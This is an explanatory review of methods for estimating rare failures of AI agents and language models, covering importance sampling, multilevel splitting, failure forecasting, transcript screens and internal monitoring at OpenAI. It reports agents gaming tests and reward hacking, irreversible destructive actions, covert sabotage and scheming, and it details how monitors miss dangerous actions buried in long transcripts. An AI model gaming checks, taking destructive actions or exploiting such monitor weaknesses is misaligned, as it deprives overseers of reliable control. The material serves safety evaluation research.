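To find a failure, the testers drew many starting conditions and ran the agent on the one where a network predicted the highest chance of failure, f(x). To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions at random, kept each with probability √f(x), and weighted the results to correct for this selection. The square root approximates the standard deviation of a rare outcome, as in Neyman's rule. If the network overstates every chance by the same factor, the error cancels, so the network only has to learn which conditions are more dangerous than others.

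| Episodes needed (search figures are medians over five agents) | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. Estimation gained less because an accurate estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, while one dangerous starting condition is enough to find a failure.

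The method depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. A simpler method in the same experiments shows the risk of relying on earlier failures. It reran the situations in which the agent had failed during training and, for one humanoid agent, found no failures, although that agent still failed in other situations. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, testers will rarely try it and will usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not protect against failures too rare for random testing to find.

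### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on a problem they could also solve by brute force. The methods estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be a model's top choice on random input. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each pairing of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,000.

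Two of the methods use importance sampling. One makes individual input tokens more common if they push the model towards the target output. The other changes whole inputs step by step, so it can also use combinations of tokens. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, works without any input that produces the target. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. The better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each of n recorded activations into two parts and recombines them into n² artificial ones, treating the parts as independent.

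Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and all three beat naive sampling, on a score that penalised underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the penalty was p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. This is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them.

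Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) pointed out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody could make this adjustment in practice, because the true probabilities are what the methods are supposed to find. They proposed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. On the same benchmark, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest targets, so they returned zero.

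The ranking of the other methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised relative to overestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, a new method by Parulekar and Liu beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. An upward bias is convenient for a safety claim, but there is no evidence yet that QLD would have it on a large model. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain at the bottom of the range. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

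### Sampling from an unsafe version of a model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. This is somewhat closer to an agent deleting a database than single tokens produced from random input are. The paper first shows that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes get harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

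To get harmful answers more often, the team built an unsafe version of the model. They subtracted the model's average internal activations on safe examples from its average on unsafe ones, and added the result to its activations as it wrote. Both versions assign a probability to every token, so the team could calculate each answer's weight exactly. To keep the weights moderate, the method can mix the two versions' token probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens. They used 10% of the requests to choose the settings.

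The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn by ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

The reference values are imprecise at this level, though. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers used for comparison contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The main comparison left out requests whose ordinary answers included no harmful ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for probabilities nearer 1 in 1,000.

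A precise estimate for one request can also be far off for very similar requests. The team had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of harm rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful rewording.

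The method needs access to the model's internals, and its estimates are affected by any errors the automatic judge makes in deciding which answers are harmful. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not use an unsafe version. They repeatedly change a text, accept or reject each change by a rule that favours extreme scores, and then correct their estimate for that preference. They report a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. Their example uses a readability score, which can guide the search because it can rise a little with each change. A yes-or-no outcome such as "the agent deleted the database" gives the search no guidance until it happens.

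### Reward hacking during training

The research group EleutherAI applied importance sampling to a model that was still changing. It wanted early warning of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks its code. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of such exploits and saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training.

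To make exploits more common, the group trained another copy of the model on exploitative solutions with the reasoning left out, then had this "donor" generate reasoning of its own. The opening words of that reasoning became the start of the studied model's reasoning. Each resulting exploit had a weight equal to the probability of those words under the studied model, divided by their probability under the donor. The group compared the estimates with exploit rates measured by ordinary sampling:

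| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

Early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Later estimates were much closer, though a few large weights could push them above 100%. The first measured rate is itself rough, because it comes from a handful of exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

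EleutherAI found a likely reason for the early errors. The donor's openings mentioned cheating from the start, but at checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits found by ordinary sampling contained no exploit-related words in their reasoning. The model's reasoning was innocent, but the code it then wrote was exploitative. The proposal almost never produced such cases, so the estimates missed the main way exploits happened.

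The trend in the estimates predicted later hacking much better than the estimates measured current hacking. The group fitted a line to the first few estimates for each type of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would later pass 10%. The AUC was 0.90 with the earliest checkpoints and 1.00 with one more. This is the chance that a randomly chosen type that passed 10% had a steeper slope than one that did not. However, there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that stayed below 10% came from models that had not trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that telling these models apart from those trained on exploits is far easier than predicting what one model will learn. The group also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, instead of the reinforcement learning that usually produces reward hacking.

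### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A developer may have tested a thousand queries and want to know how the model will behave on the next hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer in one test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The largest elicitation probabilities tend to grow predictably with the number of queries.

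The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries with higher scores. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries. This extrapolation relies on a result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, that the upper tails of many distributions approach a common shape.

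For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest query is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

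Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

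The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A forecast based on ten queries can be badly wrong when the test set happens to miss the most dangerous kind of query. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which takes one pass through the model, instead of how often full answers were harmful.

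The forecasts also assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution. A trial with real users helps, but Jones and colleagues note that it does not account for changes over time. If a new way to bypass the model's safeguards spreads among users after the test, the riskiest queries will no longer lie on the fitted line.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their estimates of elicitation probabilities, which need less computation. The forecast worked well when they randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into 30% for testing and 70% for checking. If they split the individual rewordings, as their description suggests, almost every original request had versions in both parts, which makes the test much easier than forecasting for requests on new subjects.

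### Why weights grow in long episodes

An agent's episode is a sequence of choices, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. The importance weight is therefore also a product, with one factor per step:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T, where wₜ = p(actionₜ | history)/q(actionₜ | history)

Only the agent's own choices contribute, as long as the tools and users respond as they normally would, because the probabilities of their responses then appear in both p and q and cancel. Angell and colleagues gave this formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it.

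Suppose that at each step the agent takes some risky action 11% of the time, and the altered agent takes it 20% of the time. The factor is 0.11/0.20 = 0.55 when the altered agent takes the action and 0.89/0.80 = 1.11 when it does not. The average factor is 1, and the average of its square, the *second moment*, is about 1.05. If the steps are independent, second moments multiply in the same way as the weights:

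| Steps in the episode | Second moment of the weight |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 130 |
| 200 | about 17,000 |
| 500 | about 39 billion |

With 200 steps, Kish's factor for unequal weights is therefore about 17,000, which means that roughly 17,000 altered episodes are as informative as one ordinary episode. A typical altered episode takes the risky action 40 times in 200 steps and has a weight of 0.55⁴⁰ × 1.11¹⁶⁰, or about 0.001. The weights average 1 only because extremely rare episodes have enormous weights, and a test that contains none of these episodes will usually give an estimate far too low.

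Importance sampling may still work for some long episodes. Its precision depends on how the weights vary among failing episodes, and a proposal that steers well towards failures can keep those weights similar. Testers can also alter the agent at only a few decisive steps. The weight's factors for the other steps are then exactly 1, as when the unsafe version of a model writes only the first few tokens. But testers have to know which steps are decisive, and EleutherAI shows that a reasonable guess can be badly wrong.

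### Branching from saved states

Testers can avoid multiplying weights by saving an episode partway through and continuing it several times. *Multilevel splitting* turns this into an estimate of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into stages. Suppose an agent can delete a production database only after obtaining write access and then running a migration script. In 1,000 episodes, it obtains write access in 50. Testers save those 50 states and run 1,000 continuations from them, and the agent runs the script in 40. They run another 1,000 continuations from those 40 states, and it deletes the database in 50. The estimated failure rate is

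(50/1,000) × (40/1,000) × (50/1,000) = 0.0001

If the saved states at each stage are about equally dangerous, the standard error is about 25% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 160,000 complete episodes to reach the same precision. The advantage shrinks if a few saved states account for most of the failures, because continuations from one state share the same history.

Parulekar and Liu use splitting inside a language model and measure progress by the gap between the target token's score and the highest competing score. Splitting in its ideal form gives an unbiased estimate, but their version samples from a fitted distribution of activations instead of the real one, so its estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

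For agents, the condition is easier to meet. If testers branch an episode by continuing a saved state k times, and count each continuation as 1/k of an episode, the expected number of failures is the same as for one natural continuation. The estimated rate is therefore unbiased if testers decide whether to branch using only what has happened so far and keep the episodes they did not branch in the count. After branching, the agent, tools and users must also act as they naturally would, with fresh randomness.

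*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses branching to find more failures. Its system, DIVERT, tests customer-service agents on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. After a complete conversation, a language model picks the user message where a change is likely to affect the agent's behaviour most. The system writes three alternative messages, selects the one least similar to the original and resumes the conversation from the saved state. In one example, the agent had correctly refused to cancel an uninsured reservation. In the new branch, the user gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the reservation although its own records showed no insurance.

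Nakash and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the agent and compared two ways of producing 12 conversations per task, either 12 complete runs or eight complete runs and four branches. A failure here is an incorrectly handled task, which is much more common and usually less serious than the failures studied elsewhere in this field.

| Design | Failed conversations per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
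| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 complete runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 runs and 4 branches, with the user continuing naturally | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a deliberately challenging user message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, choosing the least similar of three messages | 16.2 | 81 |

The full system found 19% more failures per token, mostly because branches do not repeat the beginning of the conversation. It found failures in only three more tasks. When the simulated user continued naturally, branching found failures in fewer tasks than complete runs did, because it explored fewer different openings.

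None of the branching designs in the table estimates the failure rate. Picking the most unusual of three messages makes the sample unrepresentative, and no weight can correct for this because nobody knows that message's probability in normal use. The version with natural continuations is also unsuitable, because the language model reads the whole conversation before choosing where to branch, so its choice depends on what happened later. A team that wants a rate as well as new failures could estimate the rate from the complete runs and use the branches only for debugging.

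### What has to be redone after a change

All these methods estimate the behaviour of a particular agent in specified conditions. They can make the number of tests much smaller, but what remains valid after an update depends on what changed:

| Method | After a change of model | After a change of tools | After a change in users' requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure predictor | Rerun the tests and check that the predictor still finds failures | The same | Reweight old runs if they cover the new requests |
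| Activation extrapolation | Record activations and fit again | Refit if tool outputs change the inputs | Refit on the new inputs |
| Unsafe version or donor | Build a new one and sample again | Sample again wherever tools affect the answer | Keep estimates for old requests and test new ones |
| Forecast from the riskiest queries | Measure every elicitation probability again | The same | Draw a new test set and fit again |
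| Multilevel splitting | Repeat every stage | Repeat from the first use of the changed tool | Repeat from the first affected request |
| DIVERT | Search for failures again | The same | Search with a new simulated user |

A change in users' requests is the easiest to handle, because testers can recalculate the weights for the new mix, much as in the earlier forecast for a growing share of database work. If backups start to fail in 1 in 100 episodes instead of 1 in 1,000, the weight in the backup example rises from 0.002 to 0.02, and the estimated failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This requires no new runs, but it assumes, as before, that only the mix has changed.

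Old episodes could in principle also be used to estimate a new model's failure rate, with each action weighted by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Long episodes cause the same problem as before, because the weights multiply across steps. If the weight at each step has a second moment of 1.05, 17,000 old episodes of 200 steps are about as informative as one episode from the new model.

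Even if a team repeats the whole procedure for each version, the comparison between versions can still be unfair, because the proposal may suit one version better than another. Between checkpoints 6 and 15 of the EleutherAI experiment, the measured exploit rate rose by half while the estimate fell by a factor of a thousand. A team with only the estimates would have concluded that the model was getting safer.

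## Experiments: how well screens find failures in long transcripts

The two-stage example assumed a screen that flags 80% of failures and 1.92% of failure-free episodes. Several teams have tested real screens on transcripts (the written records of episodes) where they knew the right answers or could check them. We can compare their results using each screen's *likelihood ratio*, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that an episode failed by this ratio. The example's screen has a ratio of 80/1.92, or about 42, so if 1 in 10,000 episodes fails, about 1 in 240 flagged episodes does.

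### Cheap signals

The screens that need the least computation use no language model. The one in *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) uses text matching and simple rules to find users who rephrase a request, correct the agent, ask for a human or say thank you, and tool calls that fail or repeat. It then uses a combined score to put transcripts with these signals first in the queue for review.

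They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. They selected 100 transcripts at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 by the signals. Three annotators, who did not know how each transcript had been selected, judged whether it was "informative", meaning that a developer could use it to form a plausible idea for improving the agent. The table uses their majority verdicts:

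| How 100 transcripts were selected | Informative | Agent failed the task | Informative, task failed | Informative, task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 54 | 37 | 28 | 26 |
| At least ten user messages | 74 | 70 | 59 | 15 |
| By signals | 82 | 52 | 50 | 32 |

Transcripts also counted as informative if they showed the agent doing something well, so the 82% is not a failure rate. In 32 of the 82 informative transcripts, the agent had completed its task. Only the random sample gives an estimate of how often agents failed their tasks, which is 37%, give or take ten points.

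Counting messages worked better than the signals for finding failed tasks. The likelihood ratio was about 4 for the message count and 1.8 for the signals. If the signals picked out a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes as well as they picked out failed tasks, reviewers would have to read about 5,400 selected transcripts to find one. The experiment did not test failures that rare.

Annotators also differed in how readily they called a transcript "informative". The most generous applied the label to 74% of transcripts and the strictest to 57%. This gap is about twice the difference between the signals and the message count, which was eight points and not statistically significant.

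### Failures spread over several transcripts

Some failures can't be seen in any single transcript. For example, a user may split a harmful project into six requests that each look innocent. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces a system called Meerkat to find such cases. Meerkat sorts similar transcripts into a hierarchy of clusters, then gives the clusters to a language-model agent along with a plain-language description of what counts as a violation. The agent looks for sets of transcripts that together amount to a violation, and scores each transcript by how likely it is to belong to such a set.

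The team used eight collections of transcripts. Five had known answers: two contained harmful projects split into parts, two contained agents gaming their tests, and one contained covert sabotage. The other three came from real evaluations of agents, and the team checked Meerkat's findings in these by hand.

In the hardest split-up cases, six relevant transcripts were hidden among about 600. The team scored each method's ranking by average precision. For each relevant transcript, this measure takes the share of transcripts ranked at least as high that are relevant, then averages these shares. A random order would score about 0.01. On the biology cases, a model that judged one transcript at a time scored close to zero, while Meerkat scored 0.142. Meerkat did much better, but most of the transcripts near the top of its list would still be harmless.

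The gains were smaller for agents gaming their tests, because a single transcript usually contains enough evidence. An agent that searched without the clusters often failed on large collections. Every method got worse on the split-up cases as the team added harmless transcripts.

Results also varied between runs on identical data. On one hard case, the team ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It ranked the transcripts better than chance in one of the ten runs at the lowest level and five of the ten at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning. Ten runs per level are too few to measure the improvement well, but a single audit that finds nothing is clearly weak evidence that a case like this has no failures.

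In 364 transcripts from real evaluations of the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Meerkat found that the developers' software was supplying the agent with answers. Replacing the affected results lowered the entry's pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7% and moved it to 14th place. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyBench, Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking as earlier audits. These counts are only a minimum for how often cheating happened.

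Randomly sampling single episodes is a poor way to find failures that are visible only across several transcripts. If the evidence is spread over six transcripts, a reviewer who reads a random half of the log has a 1 in 64 chance of reading all six. If the reviewer reads only 1% of the log, the chance is one in a trillion. Reviewers would do better to select users at random and read everything each one did, although this works only if all six transcripts come from the same account.

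### Sensitivity falls as transcripts get longer

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitoring models rarely used any longer than 100,000. In 2026, researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the start of transcripts that contained a dangerous action. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The researchers had adjusted each model's instructions so that it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

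The position of the action also affected how often models missed it. With 500,000 tokens of padding before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without extended reasoning missed 95% of the dangerous actions. More reasoning usually helped, though not for every model and test.

The researchers also tried inserting a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for dangerous actions. This helped it catch obvious ones, but not subtler ones with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Running the monitor at several points in the episode, each time on everything up to that point, caught more because the action was sometimes still recent when the monitor ran. However, ten evenly spaced checks require the monitor to read 5.5 times as many tokens as one check at the end.

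The padding came from unrelated sessions, so these figures may not apply exactly to episodes that are naturally long. The researchers also tested only brief dangerous actions, and failures that unfold over a whole episode could be harder to catch.

Reviewers who measure sensitivity on short transcripts and use it for long ones will get the failure rate wrong. Misses can increase thirtyfold only if the original miss rate was at most about 3.3%, so suppose a screen misses 3% of failures in short transcripts. Reviewers confirm the real failures among the flagged long transcripts and divide their number by 97% to allow for misses. If the long transcripts contain 100 failures, they get:

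| Increase in misses on long transcripts | Actual sensitivity | Estimated failures (true number: 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 100 |
| 2 times | 94% | 97 |
| 10 times | 70% | 72 |
| 30 times | 10% | 10 |

With a false-positive rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio is about 48 on short transcripts, slightly better than the imaginary screen's, but it falls to 5 in the last row.

The same effect can make an agent appear to improve. Suppose a screen catches 97% of failures in short transcripts and 70% in long ones, and the share of failures that happen in long transcripts rises from 10% to 50% as people give the agent bigger tasks. If the agent fails just as often as before, the screen will catch 11% fewer failures.

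Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, as in the two-stage estimate, removes this bias but does not restore the lost precision. In the example with 100 failures and 5,000 readings, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 10% would raise the relative standard error from 25% to about 53%, which is worse than the 44% from reading 5,000 random transcripts with no screen. A team should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each range of transcript lengths, with known failures placed at different points in the transcripts.

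### How well people and models locate the first mistake

The two-stage estimate treats careful review as correct. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models can read agents' runs. Annotators marked the first mistake in runs on software, command-line and bioinformatics tasks. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew and led away from a solution. Most such mistakes are far less serious than deleting a database.

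The resulting benchmark, Traverse, contains 1,423 runs. Rahman and colleagues describe them as 20 to 200 steps long, but at least half of the bioinformatics runs have fewer than ten steps. Two annotators read each run independently. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first mistake was. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved, so the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest cases, which reviewers of a real log would still have to judge.

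Six frontier models then looked for the first mistake in each run. The table also gives their F1 scores for telling failed runs from correct ones. F1 combines the share of failed runs that a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. The last row is calculated from the number of failed runs in the benchmark:

| | Software | Command line | Bioinformatics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact first mistake, best model | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
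| Exact first mistake, worst model | 7.2% | 22.7% | 36.8% |
| F1 for detecting failed runs, best model | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| F1 if a model called every run failed | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake, and that models detect failure more reliably in command-line runs than in software runs. The last row casts doubt on both conclusions, because on software and command-line tasks the best model scored only two or three points higher than it would have by labelling every run a failure. The command-line scores are higher mainly because three-quarters of those runs had failed.

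False-positive rates can be calculated from the published figures. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed runs but also about 55% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of failed runs and about 17% of correct ones. Their likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 1.9, so a flag from either model is very weak evidence of a rare failure.

The best model's guess was within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of failed software runs, which would be close enough to show a reviewer where to start reading. Rahman and colleagues also say that models do worse on longer runs within each type of task, but their preprint has a placeholder in place of the supporting figure.

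The labels show that mistakes cluster. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Correlation of this kind makes many windows from one episode much less informative than the same number from different episodes. In about 84% of failed runs, the last step looked correct, so a screen that covers only the end of a transcript would miss most of these failures.

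A separate audit looked for unsafe actions, which are closer to the failures that matter here. A keyword search found candidates, and a model judged each one in the context of the whole run. With one model as judge, the audit found 65 unsafe actions, most of them irreversible, such as deleting or overwriting data. Human labellers had marked 54% of these steps as correct, because an action can be unsafe and still help with the task. A careful review for one kind of failure therefore can't replace a review for another. Simple text patterns alone would have missed 77% of the 65, and the audit would have missed any unsafe action that didn't contain one of its keywords.

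The two judging models also disagreed about how common the worst cases were. Of the same roughly 1,150 runs that had solved their task, one judge flagged 3 (0.3%) as including an irreversible, destructive action, and the other flagged 14 (1.2%).

### Restarting the agent to find where it went wrong

Researchers can find where a run went wrong by restarting the agent from points along the run and seeing how often it still succeeds, instead of asking a reader to find the error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* applies this method to 47 failed runs of one coding agent and 60 of a weaker one, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

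The researchers rebuild the state of the agent's computer after every fifth step up to step 50, and after every tenth step after that. They let the agent continue eight times from each state. If the success rate drops by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring states, they repeat the test at steps in between to narrow down where the drop occurs. They then run 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop to confirm it, and call the step where it occurs the decisive step.

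Eight continuations are enough only for a rough screen. If the true chance of success is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 25 points, which is as large as the drop that triggers a closer look. With 32 continuations, both standard errors halve. The full procedure took an average of 331 continuations per run, including some used only to test model judges' labels.

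To check repeatability, the researchers ran the eight-continuation screen again at 30 points. The median difference between the two estimates was zero, and the largest was 38 percentage points, or three continuations out of eight. However, the two estimates naturally agree when a run is already bound to fail, because all eight continuations fail both times.

The decisive step was much less repeatable. In simulations based on the measured success rates, the full procedure found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, there was no single decisive step, and the chance of success fell over several steps. The researchers consider the *point of no return* more reliable. This is the first step from which they can show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success is below 15% and stays there. They found such a step in each of the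 47 runs.

The method exaggerates losses late in long runs, because each continuation gets only the steps that the original run had left. After step 90 the agent has ten steps to finish, so it may fail because it runs out of steps, even if it made no mistake. This happened in 6% of continuations when the original run had submitted an answer, and in 62% when the original run had reached the limit. The researchers repeated the screen on ten runs, giving every continuation the full 100 steps. The decisive step moved later by more than three steps in four of them, and for the weaker agent it moved later in all ten.

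The researchers also used the method to test Traverse-style labels. Four frontier models gave 188 answers about the 47 failed runs, and only seven named the decisive step. At about two-thirds of the labelled steps the researchers tested, the measured chance of success did not fall at all. This is limited evidence against the labels, because the method itself often fails to find the decisive step and, with 16 continuations on each side, would often miss a real drop of five points. More worrying for screening, the two newest models reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, while a human annotator reported a mistake in one of them.

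Restarts are of limited use for estimating rare failures. The researchers used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of their 150 tasks. They could exactly reproduce 74% of the runs they tried in isolated test environments. An agent that has sent emails or changed a live database usually can't be restarted this way. Also, 32 continuations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9%, which is too coarse a limit for a failure that happens once in 10,000 continuations.

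### How many transcripts to grade

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used both stages of review to look for faults in agent benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned transcripts for four problems: leaked answers, broken tools, guessable answers, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. People then graded a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and the team weighted the results by inclusion probability.

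They found real faults in five widely used benchmarks. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce published research, but its tasks often had the answer written in the code, so the agent could read it without running anything. In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human programmer's fix in the project's history and copied it.

The scanners' sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of fault. The weighting corrected a large verification bias. Among the transcripts people graded, GPT-5.4 had caught 14 of 20 unclear answer formats (70%), but its weighted sensitivity was only 25%. The 95% interval is wide, from 13% to 51%, because so few faults were confirmed.

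False alarms also depended heavily on the benchmark. The scanners flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench for leaked answers, probably because its tasks require agents to break into websites and find hidden information. A false-positive rate measured on other benchmarks would not have applied to CVE-Bench.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a team should grade. About 200 are enough to estimate how common a fault is to within five percentage points, if the true rate is below 10%. To rule out a rate above 5%, a team needs about 75 clean transcripts if people grade them, or 120 if a scanner does. The 75 and 120 come from the rule of three with an allowance for missed faults, n = 3/(ps), where p is the rate to rule out and s is the grader's sensitivity, assumed to be 80% for people and 50% for scanners. To measure a scanner's sensitivity, a team needs about 100 confirmed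 faults. Mohl and colleagues had between 10 and 62 for each type, even though they deliberately graded more of the flagged transcripts.

This advice suits faults that affect several percent of transcripts. If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, there is a 98% chance that 200 random transcripts contain no failures. The upper bound would then be 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 150 times the true rate. In the other 2% of samples, reviewers would find at least one failure and estimate a rate of 0.5% or more, at least 50 times too high. No possible result from 200 transcripts comes close to the right answer. The same goals require far larger samples:

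| Goal | Common fault | Failure of 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule out a higher rate, with people grading | 75 (for a rate of 5%) | 37,500 |
| Rule out a higher rate, with a scanner grading | 120 (for a rate of 5%) | 60,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within half its value, with people grading | about 200 (for a rate of 10%) | about 190,000 |
| Collect 100 confirmed cases to measure sensitivity | 1,000 (for a rate of 10%) | 1,000,000 |

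Screening first would reduce the number of transcripts reviewers have to read, but by less than the theory might suggest. The scanners' likelihood ratios, including those for combinations of the two models, ranged from about 2 to 13. The highest came from flagging easily guessed answers only when the two models' average score was high enough. With that ratio, reviewers would read about 770 flagged transcripts for every 1-in-10,000 failure they found, compared with 240 for the imaginary screen, and the screen would still miss almost half of the failures. A scanner designed for one specific, serious failure could do much better. To show that it does, a team would need to measure a false-positive rate well below 1% on transcripts as long as those in its own log.

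## Records: failure rates measured in deployed agents

A company that monitors its own agents has only its screen's flags and the few cases that people have read, whereas researchers running an experiment can check a screen against answers they already know. Most published records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which monitor the agents their own employees use. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research centre GovAI, identifies them as the only two companies then known to have published information about such monitoring. Both use *offline monitoring*, in which a model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and passes the most worrying ones to people.

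### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures for its internal coding agents, covering tens of millions of trajectories over five months. By then the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more severe cases to people for review within 30 minutes. IT Brief UK reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues hidden goals.

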